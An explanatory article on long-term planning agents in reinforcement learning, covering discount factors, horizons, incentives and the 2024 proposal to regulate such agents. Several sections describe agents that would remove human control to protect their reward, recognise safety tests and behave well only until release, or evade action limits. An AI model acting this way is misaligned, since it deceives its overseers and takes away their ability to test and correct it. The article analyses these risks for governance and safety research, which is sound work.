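# Long-term planning agents and the incentive for ever better long-range plans in far-sighted reinforcement learning

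## What do reward, horizon and planning mean in reinforcement learning?

A long-term planning agent is an algorithm that produces plans and prefers the ones it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell defined this class of agents in the journal *Science* in April 2024. Their main example comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Most of the terms used in the debate about such agents come from that field, where "reward", "horizon" and "planning" have narrower meanings than in everyday speech.

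In supervised learning, the more familiar branch of machine learning, a program studies examples labeled with the correct answer, such as photographs marked "dog" or "no dog", and then has to give the right answer for examples it has not seen. A reinforcement learner gets no correct answers, only a number that measures how well things are going.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has to learn to clean a flat. Its control program is the *agent*, and everything outside the program is the *environment*, including the rugs, the furniture, the cat, and even the robot's own wheels and battery. Several times a second, the program receives an *observation*, which here consists of readings from the bumper, the dust sensor and the battery gauge. An observation usually reveals only part of the situation. For example, the bumper gives the same reading against every wall. The program responds with an *action*,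 such as rolling forward, turning or heading for the charging dock. It then receives a *reward*, a single number that expresses what the designers want, such as 1 point for each gram of dust and minus 50 if the battery dies in the middle of the floor. Each round of observation, action and reward is called a *step*.

The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick an action from what it has observed. It can be a short table with entries such as "if the bumper is pressed, turn left", or a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers. Training changes the policy. An *episode* is one bounded run of interaction, such as a morning's cleaning from eight o'clock until noon, after which the robot starts afresh. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from now on. Driving back to the dock with a low battery earns no reward during the drive, so an agent that chose by the next reward would never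 do it. An agent that chooses by the return has a reason to go, because a full battery lets it collect more dust later in the morning and avoid the penalty for running out of power on the floor.

### The discounted return

In most reinforcement learning, later rewards count for less. The return is then

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The Greek letter γ (gamma) stands for the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ once more, so a reward that arrives k steps from now has the weight γᵏ. Some authors start the numbering one step later, which shifts all the weights by a single factor of γ.

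Kevin Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives two reasons for discounting. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction never ends, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. One can also read 1−γ as the chance that the interaction ends after any given step.

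Changing γ alone can change which action is best. Suppose the robot can collect 10 points now for the crumbs under the kitchen table or 100 points in 50 steps for the dust on the bedroom rug, but its battery will not last for both. At γ = 0.9, the rug is worth 100 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 points, so the crumbs are the better choice. At γ = 0.99 the rug is worth 60.5 points, and at γ = 0.999 it is worth 95.1, so the rug is better. The switch comes at a γ of about 0.955.

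The *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ) steps, is a common shorthand for how far ahead a given γ reaches. It is the sum of all the discount weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …. A robot that earns one point per step forever therefore has a return of 100 at γ = 0.99, the same as a robot that earns one point per step for 100 steps without discounting. *Finite-Sample Analysis of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that in tasks without a natural end, the effective horizon replaces the fixed task length in the mathematical bounds on performance. Because the horizon is measured in steps, its length in clock time depends on how fast the agent acts. In one of Murphy's examples, a γ of 0.95 at ten steps per second gives a horizon of two seconds.

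Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. At γ = 0.99, where the effective horizon is 100 steps, a reward 100 steps away still has a weight of 0.37, and more than a third of the total weight lies further off. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of steps after which the total remaining weight falls below a small share that the analyst picks. With a share of 1 per cent, this definition makes the horizon more than four times as long.

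| γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Present worth of 100 points in 50 steps | Steps until 1% of the weight remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.5 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 60.5 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 95.1 | 4,603 |

A large enough reward can also outweigh a steep discount. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10,000 points 50 steps away is still worth about 51 points now. An agent ignores future rewards completely only when γ = 0, and researchers call such an agent *myopic*, or short-sighted. An agent with γ near 1 and long episodes is *far-sighted*.

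### Three distances with one name

Researchers use "horizon" to mean how far into the future the objective counts reward, the length of a training episode, or the number of steps an agent looks ahead when choosing an action. These can differ by a factor of a thousand within one system, and confusing them makes an argument about far-sighted agents invalid.

Designers set the objective's horizon when they define the return. They can use the discount factor γ, or count rewards over the next h steps in full and ignore later ones. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, by Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Andrew Moore, describes both versions and notes that when the end date is fixed, the best behaviour may change as the remaining time runs down.

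Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent's horizon can be much longer than its training episodes. They tested Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward by moving forward. When only reward within a fixed period counted and the agent could observe how much time it had left, it learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward at the end, because falling after the last step didn't affect its reward. In another version, the researchers stopped each training episode after 200 steps and added the agent's own estimate of the reward it would have gone on to earn, so its objective extended past the end of the episode. This agent learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours.

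An episode can also be much longer than the agent's effective horizon. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2, a team strategy video game. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that each game, which was one episode, lasted about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 steps. Their discount factor of 0.9993 gives an effective horizon of about 1,400 steps, or about three minutes of play, so a game was about fourteen times as long as the effective horizon.

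An agent's planning horizon is how far ahead it looks when choosing an action. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Planning Horizon*, gives the example of a dog that turns round and runs when its owner calls, for a reward that comes only later. The dog probably does not act for anything months away, whereas people work now for a holiday next year. The book also calls a planner that looks only one step ahead "myopic", which can be confused with having γ = 0. An agent can look one step ahead and still be far-sighted if it judges the next state by a good estimate of the whole return that will follow from it.

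### Searching ahead and acting from a learned policy

To look ahead explicitly, an agent needs a *model* of its environment, a component that predicts the results of its actions. A vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat and a forecast of its battery level could simulate "crumbs, then dock" and "rug, then dock", add up the predicted rewards for each, and start on the route with the higher total. After each step it can repeat the search from its new position. Engineers call this receding-horizon control because the point where the search stops moves forward with each step.

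Sometimes the designers can give the agent a model of its world. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which started with the rules of Go and only had to work out how to play well. Nobody has such a model of the real world, so an agent acting in it has to learn from its own past what its actions lead to. Cohen notes that this is ordinary supervised learning, where the agent predicts what comes next from its history and its action.

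*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes *model-free* agents as looking for the best policy by trial and error alone, without trying to learn a model as *model-based* methods do. OpenAI Five acted this way. At each step, the system fed the current observation into a neural network with about 159 million parameters and drew an action from the resulting probabilities. It won 99.4 per cent of more than 7,000 games against the public without trying out future positions before it moved.

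An agent that runs no search can still behave as if it had planned. A tic-tac-toe program that learns only from the results of its games can learn to set traps that take several moves to complete. It compared courses of action during training, over thousands of games, and its policy stores the result. In discussions of long-term planning agents, "plan" therefore covers both an explicit sequence of actions and a rule for choosing actions as events unfold.

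The two kinds of agent also overlap more than their names suggest. AlphaGo combined a learned network with a search through possible continuations. Other systems use a model only in training, as an easy source of practice, and then act from the policy alone, so a "model-based" system doesn't necessarily search when it acts.

### Incentives and learned behaviour

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner gets a point for each gram of dirt it picks up, and there is a potted plant in the house. The robot could raise its score by knocking over the pot and collecting the soil, so it has an *incentive* to do that. This incentive depends only on the objective and the environment, so it exists before anyone switches the robot on. A particular robot may still never learn to tip over plants, because it may never hit the pot hard enough during training to discover that doing so earns points.

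Researchers can study incentives on paper. *Agent Incentives* (2021) uses diagrams of which variables influence which to test whether controlling a variable would be a way to raise an agent's score. Its example is a system that recommends content and is scored on the number of clicks. The system has an incentive to shift its users' opinions, since people with other opinions may click more. If the designers instead score it on the clicks predicted from users' original opinions, that incentive disappears, but the incentive to offer content that people like remains. The test cannot establish why a given agent acts as it does. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) therefore distinguishes an incentive, which depends on whether the best possible policies would gain from controlling something, from an intention, which concerns the agent's reasons for choosing its policy.

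*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) offers useful terms for separating the existence of an incentive from a learner's response to it. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to show the behaviour more often than chance, and otherwise it is *hidden*. It is *pursued* if the learner actually shows the behaviour. A learner may not pursue a revealed incentive, because the behaviour is too hard to learn or because another behaviour scores higher.

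Their experiments also show that a designer cannot count on γ to keep an incentive hidden. In one, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating rather than defecting lowers its reward in the current round but raises it in the next. With γ set to 0, only the present reward counted, so the agent should always have defected, and simple learning algorithms did. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs several learners and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. Learners now often came to cooperate, although neither the rewards nor γ had changed. This happened because the outer loop compared learners after many rounds, when earlier cooperation had already raised their rewards. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates a value for each action, also sometimes cooperated.

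Krueger and colleagues designed these games to be so simple that a learner would almost surely pursue any incentive revealed to it, so the results are weak evidence of how often the same thing happens in large systems. To remove the incentive, they tried rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier investment. This worked in the simple games but did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender.

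## What makes a system a long-term planning agent?

Under the full 2024 definition, a long-term planning agent (LTPA) is "an algorithm designed to produce plans" and to favour whichever plan it believes to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon". The host of the Center for AI Policy podcast read this definition to Michael Cohen in September 2024, and Cohen discussed it as his own.

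Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue that governments should prepare for AI systems that nobody can test safely. To identify such systems in advance, they define them by how they are designed, without reference to harm. Cohen said on the podcast that it would be invalid to infer from the definition alone that a system is dangerous, and that some long-term planning agents would in theory be "magnificent". He claims that nobody yet knows which ones those are or how to build them.

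### What each part of the definition requires

An image classifier is not a long-term planning agent because it returns a label and produces no plan. But almost any controller contains some rule for choosing actions, and such a rule counts as a plan, so the other requirements mostly determine which systems qualify.

"Designed" is the hardest word to apply. Later in the interview, Cohen described the systems he wants to stop as "explicitly designed to be maximally competent at pursuing long-term goals". On that reading, a system's class depends on the objective its engineers chose, and an inspector could classify it before training. But a system can come to favour later results without anyone intending it, as the learners in experiments by Krueger and colleagues did when they cooperated despite a γ of 0. A text predictor might also learn to plan, because planning would help it predict the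 writing of people who plan. It is unclear from the wording whether either system was "designed to produce plans".

Reinforcement learning adds another ambiguity because the definition could cover either the training algorithm or the policy it produces. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the return, so it fits the definition closely when γ is near 1 and episodes are long. The trained policy, like OpenAI Five's, may not compare any plans while it runs. Regulators can apply the definition to the training algorithm using the engineers' documents, but they learn little about what a given network does. Applying it to the trained policy requires experiments to determine whether the network favours better long-range plans.

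The system must also rank plans by the results it expects. A program that prints the same cleaning schedule every Monday produces a plan without ranking any. Since the ranking depends on the system's own forecast, which may be wrong, even a very bad planner belongs to the class. A robot vacuum cleaner with a bad map still chooses the route where it expects to find the most dust. The proposed ban therefore needs a separate test of capability, and it would cover only "sufficiently capable" members of the class.

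The goal can be anything, such as a full dust bin, a won game or a high total reward, and it doesn't have to concern the wider world. But the system has to rank plans by how well they serve the goal. A system that ranks plans by how likely a human is to write them doesn't meet the definition, even if the plans are good.

The definition gives neither a number nor a unit for a "long" horizon, so a regulator would have to choose between steps and clock time. It also doesn't specify whether "horizon" refers to the objective, the training episode or the agent's search. The objective's horizon is the most natural reading, because the definition concerns the results that lead a system to prefer one plan to another. The concern behind the definition is agents that would gain by removing human control, so a horizon is probably long enough if that gain could arrive within it. An hour might be long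 for a program that could copy itself to another company's servers in a minute.

### Cases on and near the border

| System | Does it rank plans by a goal? | How far ahead? | Does it fit the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, it follows a fixed rule | Not at all | No |
| Route planner | Yes | Until arrival | Only if a long drive counts as a long horizon |
| Chess engine | Yes | Until the end of the game | Yes if one counts in moves, but only inside the game |
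| Pure imitator of human text, asked for a ten-year plan | No, it picks likely words | The plan covers ten years, but the model does not choose it for its results | No |
| The same model inside a program that scores many plans and keeps the best | Yes | Ten years | Yes |
| Model trained by reinforcement on long tasks | Its training does | Until the end of the task | Yes, by design |

An ordinary thermostat switches the heating on below one temperature and off above another. A more elaborate one might forecast tomorrow's weather and electricity prices, compare several heating schedules and pick the cheapest. The second thermostat ranks plans by how well they meet a goal, and it isn't a long-term planning agent only because its plans cover a single day.

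A navigation app compares routes and picks the one with the earliest expected arrival. For a drive from Lisbon to Vladivostok, its plan covers about two weeks. If two weeks counts as long-term, the app is a long-term planning agent. It is harmless because it models only roads and traffic and can only suggest a route.

A chess engine evaluates a move partly by its effect on the game dozens of moves later, so it is far-sighted if the horizon is measured in moves. But it evaluates only board positions, so it can't choose a plan that involves distracting its opponent or moving to a faster computer. The definition doesn't require goals that extend beyond a game, so the engine arguably qualifies, and only the separate capability test would exempt it from a ban.

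Suppose someone asks a language model for a ten-year plan to build a chain of bakeries. A model that has learned only to imitate human text picks each word because a human writer would probably have used it. The plan covers ten years, but the model didn't choose it for its effect on the bakeries. A programmer could have the same model write a thousand plans and estimate the profit from each after ten years, then keep the best. The combined program fits every part of the definition, although nobody has retrained the model. *Position* (Osogami, 2025) describes similar existing agents, in which an outside controller breaks up a task and searches through possible continuations while a language model solves the parts. Applying the definition therefore requires looking at the whole system as well as the model inside it.

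Cohen calls long-horizon reinforcement learning agents the central example of long-term planning agents in current research, because engineers optimise them for competence at long-term goals. He would exempt systems that purely imitate humans, however good the imitation becomes. A system that imitates someone writing an essay might do enormous calculations to predict each word slightly better, but the finished essay would advance any particular goal about as well as the human's own would have. Cohen grants that someone might retrain such a system towards another objective and draw out its latent ability, though he isn't sure how easy that would be. A system retrained in this way would no longer be exempt.

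Cohen's argument limits the quality of each plan, but not the number of imitators or their speed. He welcomes the idea of imitators that supervise other imitators, because the result would resemble a human organisation. But human organisations also make long-term plans, and often carry them out better than any one person could.

Chatbots are a mixed case. Developers first train them on human text and then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, reward them according to people's judgements of their answers. In 2024 Cohen said that chatbots were technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones, and that their strength came from imitation. The human-feedback reward usually covers a single reply, so the objective has a short horizon. When developers reward a model for finishing tasks that take hundreds of steps, training favours early steps that help much later, and the system fits the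 definition by design. Experiments are still needed to determine whether such models actually plan far ahead.

### Other ways of drawing the line

In the *Agent Design Space* section of their textbook, David Poole and Alan Mackworth classify agents by how far ahead they plan. A non-planning agent doesn't consider the future. A finite-horizon planner looks ahead a fixed number of stages, like a doctor who plans a test and then a treatment. An indefinite-horizon planner, such as the navigation app, looks ahead until it reaches its goal, however many steps that takes, and ignores anything after that. An infinite-horizon planner plans to go on forever. An earlier edition gives the example of a module that keeps a legged robot upright, a task that never ends.

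Finite and infinite horizons are clearer categories than "long", but they wouldn't identify the agents that worry Cohen and colleagues. The balancing module has an infinite horizon, even though a small correction now hardly matters a minute later. A planner limited to a million stages has a finite horizon, yet it could plan years ahead.

Writers on AI risk have usually required more than planning. Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses "agentic planning" for systems that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. Carlsmith doesn't require a long horizon, but the system must carry out its plans, so a program that only writes plans for people to follow could fit the 2024 definition but not his. He considers a system worrying only if it also has advanced capabilities and "strategic awareness", which means that its models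 represent well enough how gaining or keeping power over people would affect its plans. A chess engine, for example, does not have strategic awareness.

Richard Ngo, in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), treats agency as a matter of degree with six components: self-awareness, planning, choosing plans by the value of their outcomes, sensitivity to effects over large distances and long times, coherence, and flexibility. The 2024 definition uses roughly three of these: planning, choosing by outcomes, and sensitivity to long-term effects. A system could meet that definition without being self-aware or able to adapt when a plan fails, though it would probably not be very capable.

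Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade agents on autonomy, efficacy (how much they can affect their environment), goal complexity and generality, and combine the grades into a profile for each agent. These profiles suit a regulator who wants different rules for a self-driving car and a research assistant. They are less suited to Cohen and colleagues' purpose, because they don't include time horizon and because a ban requires a yes-or-no test for whether a system is covered.

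### The testing dilemma

Cohen and colleagues want to identify these agents by their design because they think testing their behaviour will fail. An advanced agent that maximises reward has an incentive to remove human control, since people might withhold the reward. A regulator would like to know whether a particular agent would act on that incentive. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Cohen was a research fellow, raises the question of how testers can find out whether a system would bypass human control without giving it the opportunity to do so.

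If testers give a capable agent a real opportunity to escape, it may succeed, and the test causes the disaster it was meant to prevent. Testers can instead build a fake world in which the agent's actions don't have the effects it expects. If the agent mistakes this world for the real one, it tries to escape and the testers shut it down. But an agent that recognises the test can work out that it will reach the real world only if it passes, so it behaves well. Osogami compares this with job applicants at an interview and with the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected an emissions test and ran more cleanly until it was over.

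A small calculation shows how much depends on whether the agent can recognise the test. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the agent would escape if it could, and let q be the probability that such an agent recognises the test. Assume that a safe agent always passes and that a dangerous one passes only if it recognises the test. After a pass, the probability that the agent is dangerous is

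pq / (pq + 1 − p)

With p at 50 per cent and q at 10 per cent, a pass is useful evidence, because it lowers the probability of danger to about 9 per cent. With q at 90 per cent, the probability falls only to 47 per cent, and with q at 100 per cent a pass changes nothing. Cohen expects q to rise as agents become more capable. He says that hundreds of papers over several years could show that a trick works on the most advanced agents of the day, but would have no relevance to agents that can tell they are being tested.

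The dilemma also depends on the agent's horizon. An agent that behaves well in a test because of what it could do after release is following a long-term plan. An agent that counts only the reward it earns during the test gains nothing from release, so it has no such reason to hide anything. This is the best reason to define long-term planning agents by their long horizon, rather than by capability alone.

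Tests can still reveal something important if an agent tries to escape from a fake world, and they remain informative for agents too weak to recognise them. The argument also applies only to tests of behaviour, which researchers would not have to rely on if they could read an agent's aims from its internal workings.

### Banning by design and resources

Cohen and colleagues conclude that regulators should bar developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and strictly control the resources needed to build them, without waiting for test results. On the podcast, Cohen described how such a law might work. Legislators would write the definition into law, and experts would list the capabilities that would let an agent escape human control and take over infrastructure. The experts would also estimate what resources and kind of training could produce those capabilities.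 Developers could not go above that level, and governments would extend the rule abroad through treaties or by restricting access to hardware. Legislators could relax the ban once researchers knew how to make such agents safe.

Training computation would be one rough measure of capability. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single steps of arithmetic. The EU AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report models above 10²⁶. Cohen gave only a loose figure for his own rule, ten to the power of twenty-something, or maybe thirty-something.

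Such a threshold cannot show whether a system is a long-term planning agent, since a giant image classifier could exceed it and a navigation app would stay far below it. The ban relies on both the definition and the threshold, and either could be flawed. Cohen accepts that the ban would stop some harmless systems. He doubts that anyone can draw a very tight boundary, but thinks waiting for one is too dangerous. He also points out that an agent's ability to escape depends on its surroundings, since people may make the world harder or easier to take over. A fixed number of FLOPs would not reflect those changes.

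In *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen (2026) lists human imitation among several ways to remove the incentive to seize control, but notes that all of them appear to make a system less capable. A developer who kept to exempt designs could therefore fall behind one who did not. Cohen expects that avoiding a race to the bottom will take international coordination.

### Limiting what an agent does on its own

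Osogami agrees that the most capable long-term planning agents should not exist, but he thinks training computation is a poor way to identify them. Much of the reasoning ability of agents built on language models comes from computation at run time, such as searching through a tree of possible steps before acting. A limit on training computation treats two agents with the same trained model alike, even though one may plan much better because it searches for a day rather than a second.

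A regulator could also try to count run-time computation, and Cohen's description of the ban refers to algorithms that people run as well as systems they train. Osogami sees several obstacles. The computation needed for a given piece of reasoning varies widely between models, and some developers build models specifically to reason with less. If an agent stores its results and reuses them later, it's unclear where one run ends. An agent can also work out a plan slowly and then train itself to carry out the same steps at once, so that it needs much less computation for the same task. He would keep training computation as one measure among several.

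His alternative is to limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human supervision. Developers would first exclude actions that are dangerous in themselves, such as launching a nuclear weapon. The remaining actions, such as searching the web or writing a document, are each harmless under normal conditions, but a long, carefully chosen sequence of them might not be. Regulators would therefore extend the limit gradually. Once there was enough evidence that every sequence of up to 99 actions carried very low risk, they could allow 100. An agent that had not finished within the limit would have to consult a person and continue under supervision.

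Developers would send the regulator a list of permitted actions, a proposed limit with an explanation of how they count actions, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. They could leave steps with almost no outside effect, such as producing part of a word, out of the count and include only calls to other software or contacts with people. If several agents worked together, the regulator would count all their linked actions as one network. Osogami says he has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

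Regulators can apply the limit by observing actions, without knowing the agent's goals, how its developers trained it or the state of the world. The limit also applies equally to an agent whose planning nobody designed. But it doesn't identify long-term planning agents. Osogami counts writing a document as one action, so an agent could write a ten-year plan for people to carry out and use only one action. A thermostat takes thousands of actions a year without planning any of them. Osogami concedes that length doesn't directly measure risk, and he would set separate limits for different types of agent.

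Moving from 99 actions to 100 also brings back the testing dilemma. An agent that plans beyond the current limit has a reason to behave well within it, because good behaviour leads the regulator to extend the limit. Osogami warns that an agent might act harmlessly until a preset date. Tests on short sequences would then provide little evidence about longer ones, even if the regulator raised the limit gradually. He also judges a sequence without considering the situation it starts in, because nobody can observe the full state of the world. He defends this partly by noting that some systems settle into the same long-run pattern from any starting point, but he admits that real environments rarely do.

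The limit on the number of actions would work better if it changed the agent's objective. Osogami suggests that designers could build the limit into the objective, so that the agent either completes its goal within the allowed number of actions or shuts down. If nothing after that point affected its score, the agent would have no incentive to gain more time, and its horizon would actually be shorter. A counter that only stops the agent from outside leaves the long-range objective in place, so avoiding the counter becomes another way to achieve that objective.

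### Measuring agency inside the model

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose looking inside a system and measuring its agency separately from its intelligence. They divide agency into three traits. *Preference rigidity* is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks. *Independent operation* is how far it proceeds without asking people for guidance, and *goal persistence* is how steadily it pursues a goal when its first attempts fail.

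Boddy and Joseph would measure each trait with a *linear probe*, a simple formula trained to read a property off the numbers inside a neural network. Earlier researchers had used such probes to detect what a chatbot assumed about its user's age, gender, education and wealth, and to change those assumptions. Boddy and Joseph would train probes on scenarios with many steps, and an operator would then choose a level between −1 and 1 for each trait. While the model ran, the software would add a correction to its internal numbers and adjust its size until the probe gave the chosen reading. Regulators could set a ceiling for all agents and lower ceilings for sensitive uses, and insurers could charge more for agents with high readings.

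If it worked, this would avoid part of the testing dilemma, because an agent can control its behaviour in a test more easily than the internal signals behind it. Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that their proposal still needs empirical validation. That would be hardest for the agents that matter most, those capable of hiding their aims, because researchers need examples of agents whose aims they already know to check a probe, and they can't learn these agents' aims from behaviour.

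The three traits also don't capture how far ahead an agent plans. A robot vacuum cleaner that keeps driving at a closed door is very persistent but has no foresight. Another agent might ask permission at every step and still prefer actions that serve a goal ten years away. Goal persistence comes closest to the 2024 definition, but Boddy and Joseph suggest setting it high for agents in critical infrastructure to make them more reliable. To apply their definition, Cohen and colleagues would need to know how far into the future an agent's goal reaches, and the proposal includes no probe for that.

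## Why does far-sighted reward favour ever better long-range plans?

Neither the 2024 definition nor the objective of an ordinary reinforcement learner sets a level at which a plan is good enough. That objective is expected return, the return a plan would produce on average over many tries. It ranks all the available plans, and a better plan is one with a higher expected return.

Take two plans that lead to the same situation and the same rewards for the first h steps, after which plan A earns more than plan B. Their expected returns differ by

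γʰ × (expected return of A from step h − expected return of B from step h)

This is positive whenever γ is above 0, so A ranks higher. If someone then finds a plan C that matches A for a while and does slightly better later, C ranks above A for the same reason. This continues for as long as better plans exist, because the formula has no standard beyond which all plans score equally. People usually do have such a standard. Someone cleaning before a visit stops when the flat looks respectable, but a robot vacuum cleaner that earns a point per gram of dust always scores higher by collecting one more gram.

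This is partly true by definition. A plan's competence is how much expected return it secures compared with the alternatives, so any objective that favours return favours competence, even at γ = 0. As γ approaches 1, competence comes to include patience, foresight and care about rare failures. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues single out reinforcement learners that plan over long horizons "far more effectively than humans", and maximising expected return gives no reason to prefer a human-level plan to a better one.

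### When waiting pays

Suppose the robot can either start cleaning at once without a map and earn 0.5 points a step forever, or spend k steps mapping the flat, earning nothing, and then earn 1 point a step forever. Cleaning at once is worth 0.5/(1−γ) and mapping first is worth γᵏ/(1−γ), so mapping first is better when γᵏ is greater than 0.5. That means mapping can take up to 6 steps at γ = 0.9, 68 steps at γ = 0.99 and 692 steps at γ = 0.999 and still be the better choice.

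The same calculation works for other starting points. The table gives the longest worthwhile wait if the robot earns nothing while waiting and 1 point per step afterwards.

| γ | Robot now earns 0.1 a step | Robot now earns 0.5 a step | Robot now earns 0.95 a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 21 steps | 6 steps | 0 steps |
| 0.99 | 229 steps | 68 steps | 5 steps |
| 0.999 | 2,301 steps | 692 steps | 51 steps |

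A robot that already earns 95 per cent of the maximum reward has little left to gain. At γ = 0.9 it should not give up even one step of reward to reach the maximum, but at γ = 0.999 it should give up as many as 51. A longer horizon therefore justifies large investments, and it also justifies pursuing small improvements to a plan that is already good.

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) gives an agent a similar choice. AIμ is a theoretical agent that has an exact model of its environment, so the researchers could study discounting without errors in what the agent had learned. At every step, the agent could take 4 points or choose a second action that gave nothing until it had been repeated for six steps, and then gave 1,000 points. The researchers ran the agent for 200 steps at each γ from 0.1 to 1.0, in increments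 of 0.1. With γ at 0.4 or below, it always took the 4 points and collected 792 in total. With γ at 0.6 or above, it always waited for the 1,000 points and collected 33,000, the best possible result.

At γ = 0.5 the agent switched erratically between the two. Lamont and colleagues think this happened because it chose its actions by sampling possible futures, which is slightly inaccurate. At that γ, waiting is worth roughly twice as much as taking the small reward, or more, so a more thorough search would have raised the agent's score on its own objective. The experiment shows how sharply behaviour can change when the objective changes a little, but it had only two sensible policies, so it cannot show an agent moving through a long series of better plans.

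A far-sighted plan works only if the agent sticks to it. With a constant γ, a plan that is best today is still best tomorrow unless the agent learns something new, because each step of delay shrinks every later reward by the same factor. Lamont and colleagues also tried hyperbolic discounting, which some researchers use to model human impatience. At one setting, the agent planned at every step to take 4 points now and start waiting for the 1,000 points at the next step. It did this 200 times and never reached them. The paper also describes power discounting, in which the weights depend on the agent's age and its effective horizon grows as it gets older, although nobody changes its objective.

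### The price of a small improvement

Plans can also differ in reliability. Suppose a plan earns 1 point a step unless it fails at the start, in which case it earns nothing. Cutting the probability of failure from one in a million to one in ten million adds 0.9 points to the expected total over a million undiscounted steps, but only 0.000009 points over ten steps.

In both cases, an agent that maximises expected return prefers the safer of two otherwise equal plans. The horizon determines how much reward it would give up for the extra safety. If a precaution means giving up a thousandth of a point, it is well worth taking for an agent with a million steps ahead of it, but not nearly worth taking for one with ten.

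Cohen used the same odds in the Hear This Idea interview. The host had suggested that an agent might settle for a modest way of protecting its reward, since a more ambitious one would take more effort. Cohen replied that people intuitively feel that using energy is bad, but that it is unclear how anyone would build this into an agent. If some action raises the probability of maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, the agent takes it. One of the hosts wondered whether this depends on the agent maximising a sum of rewards. Cohen thinks an agent maximising its average reward would behave basically the same way. Over a fixed period, ranking plans by average reward gives the same order as ranking them by total reward.

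Over a million years, the improvement adds 0.9 of a year's reward, so the agent would gain overall even if its precautions left it without any reward for ten months. But each further improvement adds less. A second tenfold cut in the risk would add about a month's reward, and removing the remaining risk would add less than four days'. The best plan leaves out any precaution that loses more reward than it adds. So an agent can reach a point where more caution no longer increases its reward, but that point depends on how much reward each precaution adds and loses, and the designers did not choose it. Cohen describes something similar in the interview, saying that once an agent is almost certain of maximal reward forever, actions that nobody has ever tried become less attractive to it because something might go wrong.

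A long horizon also gives an agent more reason to investigate. Cohen compares an agent that cares only about the next five rewards with one that will go on acting for much longer. Suppose both have two explanations of where their reward comes from. If one explanation is a billion times more likely than the other, the agent with five rewards left should not test them. If the explanations are about equally plausible and a test gives up little reward, the long-lived agent should run it, because it can use the answer for the rest of its time. For example, a test that gives up 5 points and leads to an extra 0.01 points a step makes up the loss after 500 steps. What the agent learns may reveal better plans, so it has a reason to improve its planning as well as to choose the best plan it already has.

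### How far the discount reaches

If no single reward can exceed Rmax and none is negative, everything that happens from step h onwards adds at most

γʰ × Rmax / (1−γ)

to the return. With γ = 0.99 and a maximum of 1 point a step, everything from step 1,000 on is worth at most 0.004 points out of a possible 100. From step 2,000 on, the entire rest of time is worth less than a millionth of a point. A plan that brings in more reward after step 2,000 still ranks above one that doesn't, but the agent would give up almost nothing for it now.

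This limit depends heavily on γ. At γ = 0.999, rewards from step 2,000 onward are worth up to 135 points. Without discounting, there is no limit if the interaction never ends.

One can also invert the bound to find how far ahead a planner has to look. *Dual dynamic programming for stochastic programs over an infinite horizon* (2023) gives a formula for this distance when the planner minimises costs over an endless future. For γ = 0.99 and costs between 0 and 1 a step, the formula guarantees a plan within 0.01 of the best possible total if the planner looks 990 steps ahead, and within 0.001 if it looks about 1,220 steps ahead. Each tenfold gain in accuracy adds only about 230 steps because the weight of later costs falls so quickly.

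Discounting therefore lets designers limit how much an agent will sacrifice for the distant future, although the limit is measured in steps rather than clock time.

### Tasks with a best possible plan

Some tasks leave no room for improvement. A perfect tic-tac-toe player cannot do better than draw against another perfect player, however far-sighted its objective. In other tasks an agent could always gain more in principle, but looking further ahead stops helping.

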